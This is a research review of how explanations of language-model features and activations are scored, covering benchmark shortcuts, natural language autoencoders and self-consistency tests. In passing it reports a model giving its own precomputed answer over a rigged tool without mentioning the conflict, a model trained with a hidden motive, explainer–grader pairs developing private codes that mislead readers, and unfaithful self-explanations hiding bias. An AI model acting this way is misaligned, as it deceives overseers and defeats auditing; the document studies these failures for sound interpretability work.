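When the feature fires in a passage, the software cuts out a 17-token window around the token where the feature fires most strongly. In 91.3 percent of these windows, that peak is therefore the central (ninth) token, and the software marks it. When the feature doesn't fire, the software still marks tokens, but almost never the central one.

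Chen tested a rule that answers yes if the central token has a mark. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation or the words in the passage. The language models that originally graded the same items, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, were given the explanations and averaged 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969, because passages where the feature did not fire had 3.6 marks on average and passages where it fired had 1.9.

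Chen calls such rules explanation-free. If a rule answers yes to a share *y₊* of the firing items and *y₋* of the silent ones, its balanced accuracy is

½ × (1 + y₊ − y₋)

A score of 0.979 therefore means that the shares of yes answers for the two kinds of passage differ by about 96 percentage points. If the software marked both kinds of passage in the same way, any rule based only on the marks would give each the same share of yes answers and score 0.5 on average. Chen derives this remedy but doesn't build a test that uses it.

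Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in the silent passages but not how many there are, so it wouldn't affect the counting rule. When Chen instead assumed random positions for those marks, the central-token rule's score fell to 0.880. That is still above 0.838 on average, but the rule beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which chance could easily explain.

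Other tests contain similar clues. In 27 newer runs on 12 features of another model, the counting rule scored 0.981 and the language models 0.794. For each neuron, OpenAI's published simulation data list the five texts with the strongest activations first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout those five texts averaged 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used the clue because it hadn't seen the order of the texts.

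The presence of a clue doesn't prove that graders rely on it. The language models tested mostly answered correctly even on the few stored items where the central-token rule gave the wrong answer (16 for each model). Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which features score best, using Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev graded 49 features by simulation, first on the stored windows and then on new 64-token windows cut from web text at random offsets. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the order of the features stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.732). By the criterion Chen had set in advance, the test didn't show that the clue had reordered the features. Chen notes that this doesn't rule out reordering, and the two sets of windows also differed in length and composition.

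A grader trained on items with such clues may learn to depend on them. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens in a stored window a feature fires on, given the window and an explanation of the feature. The model scored 0.526 on new features. A copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83 percent of that. On the windows cut at random offsets, the first model's score dropped to 0.193.

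To check whether a grader uses the explanations, Chen also shuffled them, giving the grader another feature's explanation. On the new windows, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 and 0.019. The best explanation-free rule that uses a single position for all features scored 0.015. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and shuffling lowers it to that rule's level or below.

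Shuffling explanations between features is a sensible minimum, but it is an easy test to pass. Another feature's explanation is usually unrelated to the feature being tested, like "names of fruit" for feature 476. A grader can do badly with that label and still do well with "legal language", which is only slightly wrong and so more likely to go unnoticed. An explanation that works only because the explainer and grader share an association would also pass, because shuffling removes the words that trigger the association. A harder control would give the grader a slightly broader version of the same explanation and check whether the score fell.

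### How much the score depends on the setup

The scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the explanation. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They changed one part of the setup at a time, either the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the model that wrote the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. Gemini Flash was always the grader.

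They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps the same score when the setup changes, and 0 means that a feature's score in one setup doesn't help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The team counts 0.75 or more as good.

| What changed (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
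|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

For simulation and detection, the choice of examples affects scores much more than the choice of explainer. The ten highest-scoring features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but on Pythia the design accounted for less than 7 percent of the variation in simulation scores, while the draw of examples accounted for 59 percent. Fuzzing scores are unstable even when only the wording changes, which matters for self-grading because an explainer may choose wording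 that suits its own reading.

Some of this instability may be legitimate, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on Wikipedia than on GitHub. But the features with the highest simulation scores also overlapped less than chance would predict between the Pile and C4, two general collections of text. The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the features really differ, so it would be low even with fairly precise scores if all the explanations were about equally good.

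Average scores are steadier than the scores of individual features. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of text. Averaging over more draws of new passages also makes a single feature's score steadier, while asking a grader about the same passages again adds little. By a standard formula for the reliability of averages, about 14 independent draws would raise the reliability of detection scores on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.75. Reaching 0.75 on Apertus would take about 40 draws.

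Choosing between two explanations of the same feature is also difficult. Chen scored competing explanations for 49 features on ten windows each. When he split a set of windows in half, the best-scoring explanation differed between the halves in 25 to 31 percent of cases.

### What a high score supports

At best, a high score is evidence that a grader using the explanation will accurately predict when the feature fires on passages chosen in the same way as the test passages. Even this requires enough test passages, and controls to rule out shortcuts like Chen's. The predictions may fail on other kinds of passage, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that they can fail badly.

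One study tested 300 of the neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8 with the original method. For each neuron, it used test sentences built around words that the explanation covers, along with sentences in which the neuron fires. The neuron explained as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about a class on Wednesday evenings, but not on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Across the 300 explanations, the neuron fired on only 64 percent of the sentences built from the explanation, and the explanation covered only half of the sentences in which the neuron fired. A measure combining the two figures had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's original scores. All the neurons had high original scores, which tends to weaken any correlation, but explanations that scored 0.95 were clearly not much more reliable than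 those that scored 0.8.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. GPT-4's score came from only ten texts, the five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". None of the five strongest texts will reveal the error about "2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent, so the explanation can get a perfect score almost every time.

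A high score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to versions of the Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, explanations of these random models' features scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network responds to the same word in a similar way each time. A feature could then fire reliably on "pursuant", and the explanation "fires on 'pursuant'" would be correct and score well even though the network had learned nothing about law. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from random networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

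Finally, a feature can fire predictably without affecting what the model does. Huang and colleagues tested for this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had when the prompt named a different year, such as 2000. If the neuron carries the year, as its explanation suggests, the model should now answer 2001. They found little or no evidence that neurons play the causal role their explanations suggest. This may reflect how networks use neurons more than errors in the explanations, because a network can spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect.

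Bills and colleagues also used a causal test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and compares the resulting change in the model's output with the change from using the neuron's average activation instead. Because this test was expensive, the team mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. Given the later results, relying on correlation looks risky for any explanation meant to help change a model's behavior.

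Low scores also need careful interpretation, because some features have no clear pattern in the text on which they fire but a clear effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its explanation scored only 0.6 on detection. They designed a separate test for such features, in which the model writes text with and without a boost to the feature. The score is how much more probable the grader finds the explanation after reading the boosted text than after reading the unboosted text. Any bias toward the wording of the grader's own explanation should largely cancel out, because it raises the probability in both cases. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones.

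## What happens when the explainer and its checker are trained together?

The graders in the tests so far were finished models that nobody had adjusted to suit the explainer. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, the explainer and the grader are trained together, and training rewards the explainer whenever the grader succeeds. The grader still has to match a real activation, so lenient grading can't raise the pair's score, but explanations that would mislead a reader can.

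### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the code is English text. The method uses three copies of the same language model, as Anthropic describes it in its announcement:

- The target supplies the activations, and its weights never change.
- The explainer, which Anthropic calls the activation verbalizer, receives one activation in the place where it would normally receive a word. It then writes a few short paragraphs about it.
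- The grader, or activation reconstructor, reads those paragraphs but not the original passage. It outputs a list of numbers that should match the activation.

Write *h* for the original activation and *ĥ* for the grader's reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair to minimize

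loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To calculate ‖h − ĥ‖², subtract each number in *ĥ* from its counterpart in *h*, square the differences and add them up. The average runs over many activations and over the different texts that the explainer might write for each one. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. A grader that ignored the text and always answered *h̄* would get an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. If always answering *h̄* gave an average squared error of 0.5 and the trained pair's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

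Both models change at every training step. Training adjusts the grader's weights to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*. The explainer learns by trial and error. In the versions for open models, it writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like the ones that gave the best reconstructions.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the explainer and grader need a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at a random point and briefly summarizes what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. The explainer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the grader learns to produce activations from the summaries. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. During joint training, a penalty discourages the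 explainer from drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

In early experiments without the warm start, some explainers degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE rose. The loss compares two lists of numbers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in it requires the text to be readable or even related to the activation's content. If the text is true, it is because the warm start made it so or because true descriptions happen to help the grader.

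### What Anthropic found

In each of their case studies, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations with another method rather than relying on the FVE to show that they were informative.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with responses still in the original language. This discovery strongly supports the explanations, because the search could easily have found nothing.

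In another case, the team rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result. The team then traced which features had contributed to the answer, and this separate analysis supported that account.

The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's behavior. Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, used the grader to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". However, the edit worked only about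 half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

That edit might simply have given the model the word "mouse". A later experiment avoided this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and adding the resulting difference, made odd numbers much more common.

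Finally, the team gave an automated auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Even though the auditor couldn't search the training data, it uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the autoencoder, compared with less than 3 percent without it. But the explainer began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on text about the motive. Some of the successes may therefore have come from that training rather than from the activation being explained.

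The same explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims and compare each with the passage. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about names or details, and the false claims were usually still close to the topic. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that wasn't in the passage.

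The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the FVE rose. If better reconstruction depended on getting the details right, the rate of false claims should have fallen. The explanations did become more informative on tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

To test whether the grader could still pick out false claims, the team deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim did more damage than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual passages were so noisy that the team calls the grader "only a weak per-claim verifier". In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is above 1 but probably not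 by much.

Repetition is a more useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers generated an explanation for each of the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims that recurred across explanations were more likely to be true. The explanations are partly independent because each token has its own activation. But neighboring activations share much of their content, and all the explanations come from the same explainer, so a consistent mistake could recur too.

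All these figures concern claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't measure how often the explainer is wrong about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers read the explanations for themes rather than single claims, and try to confirm their findings with other methods.

### Starting from false text

If the warm start is what makes the explanations true, a bad warm start should make them false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, posted on LessWrong in the summer of 2026, changed the summaries that Claude wrote for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test whether this happens and whether the FVE would reveal it.

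Researchers first added the same sentence to every summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the explainer reliably ended its explanations with it. Joint training removed it in fewer than 100 steps, or 12 percent of the run. This is probably because explanations have a length limit and a sentence that never changes gives the grader no information about a particular activation, so the explainer does better by using the space for something else.

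The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its summaries in a way that would be hard to remove. After 100 training steps, only 9 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6 percent did. So training does remove false content that takes up space without helping the grader.

False statements that vary with the passage can help. For the last experiment, the researchers had Claude write summaries that were related to the passage but entirely false. They trained one pair on these and another on ordinary summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in explanations of 1,000 new passages. The researchers call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, not if it merely sounds convincing.

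| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, one explainer made about eleven times as many true claims as the other, but their FVEs were almost the same, so no one could tell from the FVEs alone which pair had learned from false text. Training also made the ordinary pair's explanations less truthful while improving its reconstructions.

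The false summaries still contained some true text, which complicates the result. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction. When the researchers trained a pair using only that paragraph of each summary, it reached an FVE of 0.67, so a small amount of true text might account for most of the score. The researchers also suggest that Claude may invent the same kinds of falsehood about the same kinds of passage, in which case the grader could learn to infer the passage from the falsehood. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributes to the score.

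It also covers only one small model trained on a fairly small dataset, with Claude as the only judge of truth. The percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. The researchers report that 64 percent of the claims about theme from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 explainer were true, compared with 28 percent of the claims about names and 24 percent of those about details. That pair's FVE was 0.61, lower than the 0.70 of the far less truthful Qwen pair. Comparing FVEs between different target models is risky, but this is still evidence against using FVE as a measure of truth.

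### Flipping one claim at a time

A high score for a whole explanation could come from a few of its claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a single-author preprint, tests the claims separately. Suppose an explanation describes a notice for an evening class and mentions that the class is on Wednesday. The audit works like this:

1. The grader reconstructs the activation from the explanation, and a program scores the match.
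2. Another model changes "Wednesday" to "Friday" and leaves everything else alone.
3. The grader reconstructs the activation from the changed text, and the program scores it again.
4. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim. Dingeto calls such a claim "grounded".

The score uses the cosine between the two activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

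score = (cosine − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine similarity between mismatched reconstructions and activations, so a score of 0 means chance level and 1 means a perfect match.

Dingeto applied the audit to a publicly released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. Its explanations scored 0.84 on average, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent of the 1,517 specific claims tested (4.2 percent with the loosest threshold and 1.6 percent with the strictest).

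These figures are lower bounds because the audit misses some claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7.5 percent, which is still small. One editing model that Dingeto tried made claims look about seven times as important as they were, because it often rewrote nearby text along with the claim and made a clean change only 68.4 percent of the time. The model used for the published figures made clean changes 99.3 percent of the time.

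Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89 percent of the 0.84 score, but masking the content words left only 4 percent. The grader therefore seems to rely on the general topic rather than the details. Much of the detail may not be in the activation at all. Dingeto trained simple linear readouts, called probes, on the activations, and they recovered specific facts about three times less accurately than the gist. An explainer that names a weekday may be guessing, and a grader that compares its reconstruction with the activation can't correct a guess about something the activation doesn't contain.

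Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result with a different test. The grader compared two explanations to see which better matched an activation. It chose the correct explanation over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

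The second figure comes from a sample of 35 and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. Denamganaï also treats the explainer's text as the true account. Since explainers often get details wrong, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result toward 50 percent. The study, a draft by a single author, is stronger evidence that these graders recognize topics well than it is of how badly they do with details.

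### Private codes and the swapped grader

A claim can affect the reconstruction without being true. An explainer and grader that train together can settle on a private code, in which the grader can reliably infer something about the activation from a false word. If the explainer wrote "market" whenever a story took place in a forest, the grader could learn that "market" meant a forest and reconstruct the activation accurately, but a person reading the explanation would be misled.

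To look for such codes, Dingeto needed texts for which the truth was known exactly. He generated simple stories from a template with five blanks: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. A small model read each story, and Dingeto took its activation at a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation scored 0.94, even though four of its five details were false:

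| | Story | Explanation | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggling | painting | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The grader relied on three false details, the market, the mirror and the painting, and hardly at all on the name, which was true. The painting helped it more than any other detail. Yet the activation came from a point before the story mentioned any activity, so the word "painting" can't have been a failed attempt to report something in the activation.

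Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, across two kinds of story, even though the explainers had started from correct descriptions.

Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by swapping in a new grader that had learned the same task but had never seen this explainer's output. For the details where codes had formed, the original grader's reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 percent of the claims, depending on the run. With the new grader, this fell to 8 to 23 percent. The new grader still depended on true claims, whereas a grader that was simply worse at the task should have lost the ability to use those too. The result was almost the same when the new grader had learned from descriptions with different phrasing.

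Evidence from real language models is more reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the explanations, the reconstruction moved only 2.1 percent as far as it would have if he had switched to another activation's explanation. He concludes that private conventions don't explain the grader's trouble with false claims.

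These tests should detect a code that depends on phrasing or word order. They are less suited to a code like the one in Mia's story, because a good paraphrase preserves what the text claims, including the false parts. The paraphrase "A tale set in a market" is still about a market, and so is its French translation. Swapping the grader is a better test for this kind of code, as long as the new grader didn't learn the same associations, for example from the same set of Claude's summaries.

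Codes may also have appeared in a real, though very small, language model. Dingeto trained a pair on Pythia-160M and found that the reconstruction depended on 48 percent of the explainer's words, but only 6 percent of those words were true of the passage. This matches the pattern in the synthetic stories, but the experiment didn't include a swapped grader, so it doesn't establish that the false words were a private code.

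Dingeto also tried to remedy this by rewarding the explainer for claims that affect the reconstruction. The reward rose, but the share of such claims in the audit did not, because the explainer only restructured its sentences. Changing the target model did help. While that model was training, Dingeto added small linear predictors that had to predict chosen facts from its activations, which pushed the model to keep those facts easy to recover. New pairs trained on the synthetic stories then reported the chosen facts correctly and developed no codes. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6 to 44 percent. This remedy works only for facts that the developers choose in advance, and they have to add it while the model is training.

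The remedy does make an independent check possible. Dingeto replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word hurt the reconstruction score least. This avoided about 87 percent of the penalty that a random false word would have caused, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the substitution. A separate probe that reads the activation still ranked a true word above a false one about 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent in a model without the remedy. Editing the explanation can't change the activation, but the probe is useful only if the activation encodes the relevant fact.

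### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even if explainers stopped inventing details and never developed a code, the reconstruction score would still leave out something important, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). In the paper's hypothetical example, an explanation describes an activation as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the activation, while the part about softening bad news explains what it does.

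To reconstruct the activation, the grader only has to identify which one it is, and the list of words may be enough for that. Deleting the part about bad news might then not change the score. Replacing that part with a false explanation, such as a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only to the extent that the new words pointed to a different activation. A false explanation worded similarly to the true one could score just as well.

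Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment in which Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had found a feature for Texas that became active before Claude answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and activated one for California instead, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the experiment would probably have shown that. Reconstruction can't show it, because it doesn't test what the activation does.

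They also offer a different reading of Anthropic's deletion test. They argue that a grader sensitive to truth should treat all false claims alike. But deleting a false claim related to the passage did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the grader responds to how close the words are to the topic. True claims about a passage are usually the closest, so they do best on average. This reading fits the Qwen experiments well, but it isn't the only possible one. A claim about the wrong Korean chronicle is partly right, so even a grader sensitive to truth might give it some credit.

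Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation changed what Claude did, so one could object that the explanation must have captured something about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions would respond in the same way. The evidence for the effect was also Claude's behavior after the edit, not the reconstruction score.

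This matters most for claims that nobody can check against a passage. Anthropic reports that explanations showed signs of Claude suspecting a test for 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark and less than 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe whether Claude had this suspicion, so they made prompts more realistic and pushed Claude's activations toward or away from awareness of being tested. The measure generally moved as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But it could be responding to how artificial a prompt looks or how a benchmark formats its questions, and neither requires the model to believe that it is taking a test.

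The argument is convincing about the score, but it doesn't show that the explanations are wrong about what activations do. The discovery of the faulty training data suggests that the explanations are sometimes right about causes. Šekrst and Geld accept the method as a source of hypotheses and propose a way to test them. Researchers would edit only the part of an explanation that says what the activation does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts.

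### Bringing in an outside judge

The reconstruction score doesn't reward truth, so an obvious improvement is to add a reward that does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. Mossing also worked on Anthropic's original study. After the usual 500 training steps, they trained for 50 more, in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared each explanation with the passage and several possible continuations. The explainer was rewarded for true claims and penalized for false ones.

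The explanations became substantially more accurate about the passages, with little loss on most other tests. Some of the improvement may be specific to this judge, Opus 4.8, because it also graded the final accuracy. Using the judge throughout training had worked less well, because the explainer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a notice about a Korean language program at Cornell, the ordinary explainer wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The explainer trained with the judge throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but not much help to an auditor.

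The judge can also correct only the claims it can check. It is instructed to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so those claims don't change the reward it gives the explainer. This added reward therefore makes explanations more reliable about the passage but doesn't directly improve their claims about the model's reasoning. A reader who finds the checkable claims accurate may trust the others more than the training justifies.

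Bazzani and Mossing also gave the explainer activations from 28 layers instead of one, as well as a summary of activations from earlier in the passage. Combined with the judge's reward, these changes improved results on most of their tests. In a separate version, they trained the explainer on activations averaged over as many as 256 tokens, so it could cover a long transcript in fewer readings. Even without any of these changes, the explanations contained information that the target didn't readily report. For example, Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing an essay writer's native language when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the essay.

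One of their tests examined why the model gave an answer, which is close to what Šekrst and Geld say reconstruction leaves out. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got that last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to work out the cause from the explanation alone. Its performance improved over the first 100 training steps but not after that, and none of the changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

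With longer training, the explanations became less useful for identifying when a book was written and how the model had solved a math problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing think the explainer may be replacing information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the grader, such as quotations from the passage.

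## Can a model's account of its own behaviour be tested by questioning the model again?

Researchers score explanations of features and activations using numbers recorded inside the network. They often have no such numbers when a model explains why it gave an answer, but they can question the model again and check whether its new answers fit the explanation. This self-consistency check is a form of grading by prediction in which the score depends on the model's later behavior.

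### Removing the words that decided the answer

Madsen and colleagues ran such checks on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, three families of open models from 2023. Suppose the input is a film review that reads, "The acting was great and the ending was amazing." The check takes three separate conversations:

1. The model classifies the review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. It answers "positive".
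2. The model lists the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment. It lists "great" and "amazing", and a program replaces both with the word REDACTED.
3. The model classifies what is left: "The acting was REDACTED and the ending was REDACTED."

If the model answers "unknown" once the words it named are redacted, the explanation passes. If it still answers "positive", it didn't need those words, and the explanation fails. In a variant, the model does the redacting. Nothing limits how much it removes, so it could pass by redacting the whole review, though the team didn't see this happen.

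The same check works for counterfactuals, which are inputs edited to produce a different answer. Suppose a model rejects a résumé for a senior software post. In a second conversation, it changes at most five words so that it would recommend the candidate. In a third, it judges the edited résumé, and the explanation passes if it now recommends the candidate. But if a model classifies a positive review as negative and is then asked to make the review negative, it can pass without changing a word, so Madsen and colleagues kept only the inputs that the model had classified correctly.

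The results depended heavily on the task and the model. With counterfactuals, Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon never did well. With lists of important words, Llama 2 70B did poorly on reviews but well at deciding whether a statement follows from a passage and at answering questions about very short stories. The stories are an easy case, since only a person and a place matter. Mistral, with a tenth as many weights, was far better than Llama 2 70B at naming the important words in reviews. On reviews, the most reliable kind of explanation was the counterfactual for Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the model's own redaction for Falcon 40B.

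When the team reworded the prompts for Llama 2 70B, it made little difference. Pass rates for such old models are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can pass with one kind of explanation and fail with another. A good record on word lists is therefore a poor reason to trust the same model's counterfactuals, and an even weaker reason to trust its explanations in ordinary prose, which these checks can't test.

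*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the check to prose. It minimally edits the model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the edited text to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. However, the model could also switch because it follows any confident text, in which case it would pass with every explanation it wrote, true or false.

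### What a pass or a fail shows

A failed check means that either the explanation or the test is flawed. If the model still classifies the review as positive with "great" and "amazing" replaced by REDACTED, those words may have mattered less than its explanation implied. But the model may also not have processed REDACTED as a missing word, or its answers may be partly random.

A model can pass this kind of check with a false explanation if it gives that explanation consistently. Suppose a hiring model rejects a résumé because it mentions a women's chess club. When asked for an edit that would change its answer, the model adds ten years of experience. It then accepts the edited résumé, so its explanation passes, and would pass every time. Deleting "women's" would also have changed the answer, but nobody tests that edit because the model being tested chose the edit.

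The word check has a similar weakness, because a model might answer "unknown" whenever it sees REDACTED, whatever the missing words were. A simple control is to redact "acting" and "ending" instead. If the model still answers "unknown", its earlier pass is not evidence that it named the right words. Running this control on many reviews would show how often a bad list of words passes, which is one of the two rates needed for the likelihood ratio.

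Madsen and colleagues say almost the opposite, that failures are less informative than passes. They ask whether a model can explain itself, and one failure doesn't settle that because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. But for someone deciding whether to believe a particular explanation, a clear failure is usually stronger evidence than a pass. The team also recognizes that ordinary users won't know which prompts work, and considers even one prompt that produces unfaithful explanations a significant problem.

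### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that questioning a model again doesn't test whether its explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer, but these tests only compare some of the model's outputs with others. A model might use one set of weights to produce its answer and another to produce its explanation, and the answer and explanation could still agree. In their view, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

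One study compared the existing tests by running them on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. If the tests all measured faithfulness, they should have given a model roughly similar scores. But on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, their scores for the base version of Llama 2 7B ranged from 1 to 65 percent.

Three of the tests show why. They examine the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the first, researchers suggest an answer to the model, and the reasoning fails if it doesn't mention a suggestion that changed the answer. In the second, they insert a mistake into the reasoning, which should change the answer. In the third, they paraphrase the start of the reasoning, which should not change the answer.

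| Share of examples that passed | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B (chat) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 1% | 47% | 100% |
| Inserted mistake | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 59% | 100% |

GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in its input, so it passes every test where its answer should stay the same and fails every test where its answer should change. Neither result is evidence about its explanations.

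Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that gets a little closer to the model's workings. For each token *j* of the input, they estimate φⱼ, the token's average effect on the probability of the model's output when it joins different selections of the other tokens. They then convert these effects into shares:

rⱼ = φⱼ ÷ Σ|φᵢ|

where the sum runs over all the input tokens. They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation, averaging over the explanation's tokens. The score is the cosine between the two lists of shares, which is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same proportions. Suppose only two words matter in a review. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.1 for the answer but 0.2 and 0.8 for the explanation, the score is about 0.35.

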